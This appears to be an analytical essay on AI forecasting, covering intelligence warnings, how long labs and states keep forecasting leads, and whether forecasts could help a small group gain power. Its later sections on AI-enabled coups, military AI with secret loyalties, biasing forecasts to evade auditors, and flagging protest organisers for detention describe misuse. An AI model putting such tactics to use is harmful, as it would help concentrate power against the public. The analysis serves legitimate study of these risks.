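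OpenAI sells the kind of system that would do this planning, and the paper includes no experiment in which AI sets such traps in a realistic conflict. It also lists what would enable AI to surpass people at strategy as one of the main unknowns. But the argument shows a weakness in Weisiger's, which is most convincing when both sides understand the game equally well. The two arguments are closer than they seem, because Weisiger also expects AI to widen the gap between militaries that have adopted it and those that are unprepared for modern war. Weisiger mainly denies that AI would give as large an advantage against an advanced rival. Such a rival would probably have good planning tools too, so neither side could plan much further ahead than the other.

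### Two warnings that came true

In the two-pass game, a defender who foresees the attack wins four times out of five. The defenders of Crete in May 1941 had this kind of foresight and lost. They learned from Ultra, the intelligence from deciphered German signals, that German paratroopers were coming, and later that supply problems had delayed the invasion. According to NZHistory's *The Battle for Crete*, perhaps no other defenders in history have known so much about an enemy's intentions. They also had far more troops and heavy weapons than the attackers, according to Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*. By the end of the month they had evacuated the island. EBSCO's *Battle of Crete (World War II)* gives 17,325 British casualties, most of them prisoners, and 5,670 German casualties.

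According to NZHistory, one of the few things the British did not know about the German invasion of Crete was how the Germans would divide their forces between sea and air. This mattered for deciding where to station troops, since a battalion watching a beach can't also hold an airfield. A forecaster that gave a 99% chance of an invasion of Crete that month would have had an excellent Brier score without answering this question. The warning still helped, because paratroopers are vulnerable when they land, and these landed among people who were expecting them. The losses so appalled Hitler that he never ordered another large airborne attack.

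Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments had accurate intelligence and took the unusual step of publishing some of it to discredit Russian disinformation. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes American claims that Russian commanders had received their orders, and President Biden telling reporters he was convinced that Putin had decided on war. But critics scorned the repeated alarms and compared them to the boy who cried wolf.

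The doubters may have been reasonable even though the warnings were accurate, because how much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how far they trust its source. Suppose someone thought an invasion 20% likely before hearing the warnings. They believed Washington would issue such warnings nine times out of ten if an invasion were coming, and three times out of ten if it weren't, whether by mistake or as a bluff. They should then raise their estimate to 43%. If they had instead put the false alarm rate at one in twenty, they should raise it to 82%.

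Governments find it hard to earn this trust because showing their evidence could expose their spies. An AI forecaster that used only public information could publish its sources and its full record, including false alarms, though it might be less accurate than the spies. A warning also has to do more than be believed, since Russia invaded even though its plans were public. This one case cannot settle whether shared forecasts can prevent wars.

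### Will machines prevent surprise?

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI can protect states from surprise attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), he expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but argues that surprises will continue, mainly because the necessary data are often missing, opponents plant false information, and leaders misread or ignore what they receive. He developed the argument in April 2026 in the Lawfare essay on the AI oracle.

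Brenner illustrates missing data with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the dangers. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which gives some reason to agree, although AI forecasters also search for current news.

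On ordinary questions, secret data seem to matter less than Brenner's argument implies. AI forecasters have matched skilled people by using the open web. fp21's research review *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports that people with access to classified information forecast no better than outsiders. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* argues that true secrets have become much rarer. In forecasting tournaments, forecasters have kept beating 50% guesses on political questions, which they could not do if their probabilities meant nothing. These results count against Brenner's description of the future as too indeterminate for probabilities to capture.

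Those results are much weaker evidence about surprise attacks. Someone has to think of a question before it can appear in a tournament, and a benchmark's average score can hide a catastrophic mistake. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an attack like Pearl Harbor and it happens, this adds only about 0.001 to their average Brier score over 1,000 questions. The gap between superforecasters and the general public was 34 times as large. A forecaster can therefore reach parity on average and still fail at the moments Brenner cares about.

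The tests also involve little deception, since few people have a reason to fool a forecasting bot about a tournament question. But a state preparing an invasion would want to fool its enemy's bots, and it could plant fake reports that its troops are going home. Averaging many runs doesn't correct the error if every run relies on the same fake reports. Secret information could expose them, so it might matter much more in this case than it does in tournaments.

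The evidence best supports Brenner's point about closed minds. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it was about to. Brenner's more recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. In one experiment in the fp21 review, people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate.

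AI makes it cheaper to consider unlikely events. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the idea too improbable. At $8 a forecast, a navy could now ask about a thousand improbable attacks for $8,000, without taking up senior officers' time. Someone would still have to take the forecasts seriously, and 3% is easy to dismiss even when the usual figure is 0.1%.

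### What governments are using

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), by an American and a British research group, is the most detailed public account of AI for strategic warning, meaning early notice of wars, coups and similar shocks. It found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, and that people still did most of the warning work in both the United States and Britain. It divided the available models into three kinds. Some estimate a country's risk of instability up to two years ahead, some forecast the outcome of a scheduled event such as an election weeks or months ahead, and some predict where an event will happen in the next few days or weeks.

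A few systems had reported successes. The American military used Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The CIA has tried using AI to help its analysts anticipate foreign leaders' decisions, which is close to what a negotiator in the land example would want. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought this would remain difficult even with excellent classified intelligence, because leaders can be impulsive and some deliberately mislead.

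They published this in April 2025, before AI forecasters reached parity with skilled people, so their verdict on the technology is probably out of date, but the problem of rare events remains. Suppose a system watches 200 pairs of rival countries, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in any month. Two or three wars begin in a year. If the system catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the peaceful months, it produces about two correct warnings a year and 24 false ones. The chance of war after an alarm is therefore about 8%, or 83 times the usual risk. That is well worth knowing if the precautions are cheap, but a minister may start to ignore the warnings after ten false alarms.

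Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using AI mainly to track the conditions that make conflict likely, and to work out what could follow once a shock has happened. They compare this to mapping dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike a match. This approach would need far more data than governments have. Most collections of past conflicts contain a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and the researchers want tens of thousands, along with data from unusual sources such as dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. They recommend that the American and British governments first collect these data, then build a set of separate models, and finally build a single simulation that would run thousands of times to show how a conflict might break out.

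Military interest has continued to grow. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI as spreading widely and gaining new uses in war and intelligence. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks urges American intelligence agencies to give more weight to leaders' public statements as evidence of what those leaders intend. Language models are well suited to that work because they can read large numbers of speeches in many languages, but a leader who knows this can write speeches with the models in mind.

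Much less is public about China. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect America's adversaries to invest heavily in similar tools, but that doesn't show that China has a working system. It does have models to build one with, including DeepSeek 3.2, which did well in Metaculus's spring tournament. A Chinese ministry could add intercepted cables and files on foreign leaders, as an American agency could, and neither would have any reason to enter the resulting system in a public tournament.

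## How long can a lab, firm or state stay ahead?

Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If a fund finishes the world's best scaffold in January, anyone may be able to match its January forecasts by October with a newer model and a simple prompt. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots beat bots without elaborate scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question, where points measure how much better a bot did than the other entrants. The simpler bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month as newer models came out. At that rate, they would need about nine months to make up 8 points, the middle of the range, or from five and a half to twelve months across the full range.

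The nine-month estimate is probably too high. Metaculus picked the top five after seeing the results, so part of their lead must have been luck. The estimate also assumes that models keep improving at the same pace. If they now improve twice as fast, 8 points amount to only four and a half months. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

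But the fund can replace its January model with each new one, keep its old scaffold, and move ahead again, as long as the scaffold still improves the forecasts. The scaffold could stop helping as models learn to plan their own searches and check their own work, which is much of what a scaffold makes them do.

Rivals can also build a similar scaffold. Among the bot makers Metaculus surveyed that autumn, the ten best had spent from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, and time spent barely correlated with score (r = 0.08). The best open-source bot came ninth. Anyone may copy its code, and its author has published an account of how it works. A secret scaffold might keep its owner ahead for longer, but the public contests give little reason to think a competent rival would need years to match it.

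### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A laboratory can use a new model months before it goes on sale. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a rare look at the company's progress. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that it mentions an internal model that scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, while the best public model scores 179.4. A commenter there estimated that the index was rising by about 2 points a month, which would make the gap about three and a half months.

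The gap grows between releases and shrinks when a new model comes out, so one day's figure could be misleading. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated an average gap of about 5 points from late February to late September, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back its public model Fable.

Nobody outside the labs seems to have scored these internal models as forecasters. If their forecasting improves at the same pace as Metaculus's plain bots, a head start of three and a half months would add about 3 points per question, or 6 if the pace has since doubled. The best scaffolds added 5 to 11 points. An outsider with a public model and a good scaffold might keep up with a lab that only asked its newest model for a forecast, but not with one that also built a good scaffold.

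The same delay now matters more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If progress doubles from 1 point a month to 2, a public model three months behind trails by 6 points instead of 3.

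The delay may also get longer, for reasons the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives in an essay published that same December (Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). Before a release, a laboratory has to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and train the model for everyday tasks such as making slides, which all takes effort away from building the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. Patel expects the leading laboratories to stop releasing anything close to their best models.

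Some people inside the companies want to keep the best models internal for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think these can be released safely. Outsiders have seen some of what such models can do, since an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. One proposal is to keep the models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. A laboratory could likewise sell probabilities without giving customers access to the forecasting model that produces them.

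The evidence that laboratories already use their private models to plan is hearsay. In a footnote to the August essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports a draft reader's suggestion that AI companies are making strategic decisions on the advice of unreleased models. He describes this reader as having good judgment but "minimal inside information". It would be surprising if nobody at these companies had asked such a model for advice, but that would not mean they rely on it.

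Patel proposes that no laboratory should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. A laboratory could still forecast or trade with a secret model. But as long as it kept the model secret, it couldn't use it to build the next one, so maintaining a long private lead would slow its own progress.

### Spending more on each question

An actor with the same model as everyone else can still buy more computing power to run it. Longer reasoning won in all of the eight pairs of bots, and Metaculus's autumn survey also suggests that more computing helps. Prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, and the others about 7 times. The top 15 spent about $1.40 a question, while the bottom half of the winners spent about $0.50. People who spend more may also be more careful in other ways, so the money may not explain the whole difference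 in results.

These are small sums, and nobody seems to have published a curve showing how accuracy changes as spending rises from $1 to $10, $100 and $1,000 a question. There is good reason to expect diminishing returns from one common use of the money, which is averaging more runs of the same system. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to one run but not those common to every run. If one run's errors add *v* to its expected Brier score, and a share *s* of this comes from common errors, then the errors left after averaging *k* runs add

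*v* (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*).

Suppose *v* is 0.02 and half of it is common. One run loses 0.02 to error, five runs lose 0.012 and 25 runs lose 0.0104. The first fivefold increase in cost improves the score by 0.008, and the second by only 0.0016. A million runs would still lose 0.01.

More money could reduce the shared errors too, if it paid for different models or for reading sources that no cheaper system reads. Pruet and colleagues write that AI abilities in general may improve gradually as a country adds computing power, or may jump at certain thresholds. Estimating the probability of a single event looks more like the gradual case, because a forecaster already close to the best possible estimate has little left to gain. Planning several moves ahead of an enemy looks more like the case with jumps.

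### The gap between states

States differ far more in computing power than in access to models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce chips with about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

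In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures and sales records to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and then estimated from the sales records which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

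China also rents chips abroad. In *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The chips' owners can end these rentals, though, and in November the United States moved to stop them.

How much this matters for forecasting depends on how many forecasts a state can use. If the whole price of an $8 forecast pays for H100 time at $2 an hour, each forecast takes four hours on one chip. The Horinger site could then produce about 490,000 forecasts a day and Colossus 2 nearly 7 million. A foreign ministry would struggle to read even a thousand a day, so the smaller site is more than enough for ordinary questions.

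The gap matters more for causal questions. If a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no circumstances, there are about a million combinations. Forecasting them all would take Horinger about two days and Colossus 2 less than four hours. That difference could matter in a crisis, if the method works at all.

A country's total computing capacity is also a poor guide to how much its government could use in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to take over computing power for a national purpose and that power being ready to use. Suppose one country has ten times its rival's computing power but needs 30 days to take it over from private customers, while its rival needs one day. In a two-week crisis,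 the rival's government would have more computing power available, because the larger country's takeover would not finish in time.

Most countries have very little AI computing power and few models of their own, and rent what they need. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute, such as one over taxes. Such a state could suddenly lose its ability to forecast with AI, even if no rival's forecasts had improved.

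### Private data and old forecasts

Private data may be the hardest advantage to copy. Even a rival that can afford chips and programmers can't buy last year's intercepted cables or a bank's record of its clients' orders. It is less clear how much such data improves forecasts. Metaculus reviewed about 80 outside papers and other sources and found none that tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions using its private documents. Metaculus suggests that AI forecasters could do noticeably worse on these questions because their models learned mostly from public data.

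Even a rich developer needs time to build a record of past forecasts, because the events have to happen first. A trader needs such a record to know how far to trust the forecaster over the market price, and a developer needs one to tell whether a change has helped. Suppose a change improves the average Brier score by 0.01, about a third of the gap between superforecasters and the general public. On a single question, luck typically makes the two versions' scores differ by 0.15. The developer needs about 900 settled questions before the improvement is as large as the usual 95% margin of error. At 100 questions a month, that takes nine months.

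Developers can try to save time by testing a system on questions about past events. But a model may have learned the answers in training, and it can't reliably forecast without using them. Searches can also turn up articles written after the event. An organisation that has saved the news, prices and internal reports it had on each date can run a fairer test than a newcomer who has to reconstruct them later.

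Even with this advantage, an organisation has to keep collecting questions and outcomes to stay ahead. Questions settled in 2025 can't fairly test a model trained on data from 2026, and a list of an old model's mistakes may not describe the new one's. An advantage from secret sources can also end, as when the other side changes its codes and a codebreaker can no longer read its telegrams.

Customers' questions may be an unusually good source of private data for a company that sells forecasts. If several shipping firms ask in one week whether a strait will close, their questions are a clue that it might. The company's contracts may forbid it to use customers' questions this way, and customers who worry that it will can run an open-weight model on their own machines.

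### How rivals catch up

Open-weight models limit how long anyone can profit from an ordinary model that others can't use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
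|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The delay grows until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If Anthropic's internal models are two to three and a half months ahead of its public ones, the best open-weight model is roughly five to six and a half months behind the best private one.

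Other measurements give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Nobody seems to have measured the delay for forecasting, but one result is encouraging for followers. Mantic trained an open-weight model on questions that had already been settled, and in a test on past questions it forecast about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. However, Gemini 3 Pro was no longer the best model by then, and tests on past questions tend to overstate accuracy.

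Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also helps rivals catch up. They need access to those answers, so a company that publishes thousands of forecasts with its reasoning is exposed in a way that a laboratory keeping its model entirely to itself is not. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on China's access to American technology, describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block distillation, chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. It puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so Raschka's figures don't yet show the restrictions having that effect.

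Ideas are harder to block than chips. Bridgewater published most of its recipe, and Metaculus regularly publishes what the winning bots did. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and researchers can take that kind of knowledge to a new employer. They remember which experiments worked and, perhaps more usefully, which failed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence because it could "accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could save a good deal of time by learning a few facts. None of these works measures how quickly such facts get out.

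### An auction and a shipping route

Suppose a government auctions a 20-year lease on a port in March. The lease is worth $100 million if a trade treaty passes and $20 million if it doesn't. Most bidders give the treaty a 50% chance, so they bid up to $60 million. One company has a forecaster six months ahead of its rivals'. The forecaster is well calibrated and gives the treaty either an 80% or a 20% chance, equally often. At 80%, the lease is worth $84 million on average, and the company buys it for just over $60 million. At 20%, it is worth $36 million, and the company doesn't bid. The forecaster earns the company about $12 million on average, assuming nobody suspects that the company knows more. Its rivals get the same forecaster in September, but they can't bid for the port again until the lease runs out.

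If the firm that sends a ship through the strait every month has the same six-month lead, its forecaster saves it $4,000 a month, or $24,000 by the time a competitor gets one too. After that the two firms face the same costs, and the competitor has missed out on only $24,000 in savings.

If the auction were a year away instead, the company's lead would be worthless, because its rivals would catch up before anyone bid. The company should therefore press for an early auction, and rivals who know they are six months behind should try to delay it. Delay won't help them if the company replaces its forecaster as fast as they catch up, as a lab that always has the next model first might.

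## Could better forecasts help a small group gain or keep power?

The company in the port auction made about $12 million on average from being six months ahead. It could spend that money on computing power, improve its forecasts and win the next auction too. This could repeat, with better forecasts leading to better choices, which bring in money and influence that can be used to improve the forecasts again. A group that started slightly ahead could end up far ahead and use its wealth to gain or keep political power.

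Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a version of this warning in *Design sketches* (2026), though it mostly writes in favour of forecasting tools. It imagines anyone getting a superforecaster's answer as easily as running a web search. But if accuracy keeps rising with spending on inference compute, which Forethought doesn't test, the people who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. The tools could also help people scheme for their own benefit at the world's expense. Forethought still guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them.

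*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, raises the opposite possibility. If performance comes to depend more on inference compute and less on expensive training, more companies could build leading systems, which would spread power. These views could both be right, because many people can afford to spend $1,000 on one important forecast, but very few can afford it for every decision.

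### Do the rich get more from information?

This kind of loop requires the richer party to earn a higher rate of return than its rivals, not just a profit. If everyone earns 10% a year, someone who starts with twice as much money as a rival will always have twice as much.

In *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1986) gave a reason to expect this. A forecast of next year's returns costs the same to produce whether its buyer invests $1,000 or $1 million, but it is worth far more to the buyer investing $1 million. The richer investor should therefore pay for a more accurate forecast.

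In Arrow's model, investors bet at fixed odds on the exact value of some unknown number. Someone who knows it to within five units can concentrate their money on a range half as wide as someone who knows it to within ten, and so wins twice as much per dollar. Halving the error takes four times as much information, just as halving an opinion poll's margin of error takes four times as many interviews. If an investor starts with wealth *A* and no information, and spends *I* on information, their final wealth is proportional to

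(*A* − *I*) √*I*.

Final wealth is highest when the investor spends a third of their starting wealth, *A*, on information, and it is then proportional to *A*^(3/2). An investor who starts with four times as much as a rival therefore ends up with eight times as much. If both reinvest everything on the same terms, the ratio rises to about 23 after the second round and 108 after the third.

The model implies that someone with 100 times as much to invest earns ten times the rate of return, which Arrow called not credible. The data he cited showed richer people earning higher returns, but the difference was much smaller. One of his explanations was that information can remove only part of the uncertainty. The model's fixed odds also exaggerate the effect, because large bets move prices in real markets.

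*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes a similar loop for ordinary firms. A firm that predicts better makes better goods, so it sells more, collects more data from its sales and predicts better still. When data are scarce, this loop can speed up growth, but a firm with very little data can get stuck because it sells too little to collect more. Later, the gains shrink because errors can't fall below zero and some of what the firm wants to predict is random. Old data also lose value as the world changes. Data can sustain growth only if firms also use them for research and development. By analogy, a laboratory that used its forecasts only to make better bets should eventually slow down, but one that used them to choose better AI research might not.

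A ceiling on accuracy would stop a group's forecasts from improving, but the group could still get richer relative to others. This would happen slowly if it earned only the few extra percentage points a year that hedge funds using AI seem to earn. So the loop depends heavily on whether the group's returns stay unusually high as its investments grow, and the public evidence from trading suggests that they usually shrink.

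### Who controls the oracle

The worry about who controls a question-answering machine is older than today's AI forecasters. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, Bostrom warned that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. An oracle seems safer than an AI that acts in the world because people decide what to do with its answers, but he thought it less obvious than it seems which kinds of AI are safest, partly because of the danger of depending on a single human. One reader of the summary, the science writer Clay Farris Naff, concluded that it might be safer to build an AI that could refuse a genocidal order.

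Bostrom had in mind a machine far more capable than an AI forecaster. But a group can use a forecaster to plan by asking it how likely each of many plans is to succeed and choosing the best.

This method also favors plans whose chances the forecaster has overestimated. Suppose a group compares 1,000 plans for staying in power. Each has a 10% chance of success, and the forecasts are typically off by 3 percentage points. The plan with the highest forecast will appear to have about a 20% chance, although it is no better than the rest. A group that didn't allow for this would become more overconfident the more plans it compared. The group would also need forecasts of what each plan would cause, and no studies show that AI can make these reliably.

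*Superintelligence 8*, another summary for the reading group, quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The objection seems even stronger when the gain is only in forecasting.

### How much of the case rests on forecasting

Forecasting is a fairly small part of the wider case that AI could concentrate power. 80,000 Hours describes three dangers: a small group could use AI to seize control of a government or other institution, it could become rich enough to bypass institutions, or other people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and resist. The first two columns of the table summarise some of the routes to power it describes, and the third is an inference about how forecasting might help.

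| Route to power | What does most of the work | What forecasting might add |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup using AI | Military AI that obeys one leader, has secret loyalties or falls to hackers | When to act, and which forces will stay out |
| Outgrowing the rest of the world | AI workers and a monopoly on the best AI | Better investments |
| Persuasion campaigns | Arguments, money and favours tailored to each person | Whom to approach |
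| Biased AI advisers | Other people's dependence on the advice | Forecasts that form part of the advice |
| Overwhelming cognitive advantage | Superhuman strategy and persuasion | Opponents' likely moves |

Foresight is central only to the last route, which 80,000 Hours considers the most like science fiction. Most of the others depend on replacing people who might refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with enough AI workers would not have to persuade so many people to help. A group with only a better forecaster might know that its soldiers would refuse an order, but would still need soldiers to carry it out.

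Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, also centres her argument on AI replacing human labour. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a loop between money and labour. A billionaire who wants more work done today must find skilled people willing to do it, and organisations become hard to run beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could pay to run more copies. Hadshar expects organisations with the best AI to understand events better and make better strategic moves, but she mainly imagines this happening because they have the equivalent of millions of extra workers. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its level at the time of the interview.

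In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only if AI helps a small group gain power, the group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. They include unequal access to AI-powered analysis among the ways to disempower people, along with censorship, disinformation and manipulation. A forecasting lead could therefore contribute to extreme concentration, but it would not make a group's power permanent if rivals could still catch up.

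### Using foresight against opponents

Even so, a forecast could make a large difference at a critical moment. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. The plotters' success then depends on correctly predicting which forces will stay out. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI forecasters on this kind of task, but simple examples show how foresight might help.

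Suppose a group wants parliament to pass a law and needs three of the five undecided votes. It has time to lobby only one member. Two of the five are privately 90% likely to vote for the law, two are 10% likely and can't be persuaded, and one could go either way. If the group does nothing, the law has a 50% chance of passing. If the group picks a member at random, it will probably waste its effort, and the chance rises only to about 59%. If a forecaster identifies the member who could go either way, the chance rises to 84%.

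Lobbyists and party whips already do this kind of work, so the group gains only if its forecaster is better than they are, and only by the difference. Its opponents can also approach the same member. 80,000 Hours imagines AI giving lobbyists more to offer, including highly personalised appeals and help with re-election. That would require persuasion as well as prediction, and some of it might be illegal.

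Better forecasts could also help leaders choose when to act. Suppose a president can hold an election on any of eight dates, and the chance of winning on each is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. A president who picks a date blindly has a 50% chance of winning, while one who can foresee all eight chances and picks the best date has about a 69% chance. Opinion polls already provide some of this advantage in countries where the government chooses the date, and fixed election dates would remove it.

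Predicting opposition may be the most dangerous use, because it can work even when the forecasts are poor. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million would organise protests against the government. A forecaster flags 900 of them, along with 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Each person on the list has only about an 8% chance of being an organiser, and no fair court would convict anyone on that basis. But a government that ignored the courts could detain everyone on the list, including 90% of the organisers.

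Such a forecaster would need a lot of personal data, which a government can often collect more easily than its opponents. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *The Perils of AI Predictions*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime" because people who want to predict others' lives have a reason to watch them.

### Biased and withheld forecasts

A group can also gain power from forecasts that other people believe. Suppose a company makes 1,000 calibrated forecasts a year, 20 of them about laws or rivals that affect its business. Before publishing those 20, it shifts each by 20 percentage points towards what it wants people to think. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 on each of the 20 questions, but worsens its average over all 1,000 by only 0.0008, so the bias is hard to see there, as a missed surprise attack can be.

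An auditor who looked only at the suspicious questions would still struggle to detect the bias. If the honest forecasts were near 50%, luck would typically change the effect of each shift on the score by about 0.2. Even if the auditor could compare the shifted forecasts with the honest ones, it would take about 100 shifted questions before the bias was as large as the usual 95% margin of error.

Some biased forecasts would never be scored. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies. A government council, whose AI systems are all built on technology from one of those companies, produces economic models that predict economic collapse if the president goes ahead. The proposal fails, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was accurate. A false forecast can also cause what it predicts, as with the failing bank. If commanders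 will join a coup only when they expect it to succeed, a trusted forecast of success could persuade them to join.

A company can mislead people by choosing which forecasts to publish, even if every forecast is honest and perfectly calibrated. It might make 20 forecasts about a proposed law, ten encouraging and ten worrying, and publish only the worrying ones. Outsiders could detect this only if they knew what other questions the company had asked. The company could also withhold all 20 and act on them privately. Publishing the list of questions before making the forecasts would make it harder to leave out inconvenient answers.

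Comparing several forecasters would help if they were independent. But the best-placed bots in Metaculus's spring survey all ran on models from one series, so any bias in those models could affect them all. 80,000 Hours notes that a company might unintentionally train a model in a way that favours its own interests.

Hadshar thinks journalists and judges may be the most important users to protect, because they can act as stronger checks on power than the public as a whole. She expects events will eventually move too fast for them to follow without AI. She accepts that people might stop trusting an obviously biased system, but she worries more about one whose bias is too subtle to drive them away.

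### When prediction is a form of control

Carissa Véliz thinks people have long used predictions to influence others. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) quotes the main lesson of her book *Prophecy*: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." In a podcast interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she argues that many predictions are veiled commands. For example, someone who says it will rain may be telling a friend to take an umbrella. When a financial agency predicts trouble for a country, investors may leave and cause that trouble.

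Véliz gives an older example in Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*. King Louis XI of France planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked the man how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis spared him. The prediction protected the astrologer as long as the king feared it might be true, whether or not it was. Véliz also describes people who threatened a journalist in 2026 to make him change his report of a missile strike, because they stood to win $900,000 on a prediction market.

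Véliz also argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, they do so because someone is controlling what those people do. For example, it is easy to predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow. Harford is similarly uneasy about accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. But Véliz's general claim is too strong. Tournament forecasters predict elections and wars with some success without controlling them, and a candidate with a huge lead in honest polls can be very likely to win a free election.

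It is more convincing that power improves forecasts than that forecasts bring power, because people who control an outcome can easily predict it. A government may accurately predict which newspapers will close because it is closing them. Outsiders should therefore judge a powerful group's foresight by its record on questions it can't influence. Attempts to control people through predictions can also fail. Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest in their 1971 fight, but Frazier won, and according to Véliz the prediction made him fight harder.

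### What could stop the loop

Diminishing returns could stop the loop, and so could rivals, who can often catch up within months. A group would then have to use each temporary lead to gain something lasting, such as a change in the law.

Courts, regulators and voters could also respond if they could see what the group was doing and had time to act. A private forecast may leave no trace, but a large purchase of chips or a campaign to change the law is harder to hide. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to investigate and act. In that time, the group's size relative to its rivals would grow by about 30% if it doubled every four years, and 64-fold if it doubled every three months.

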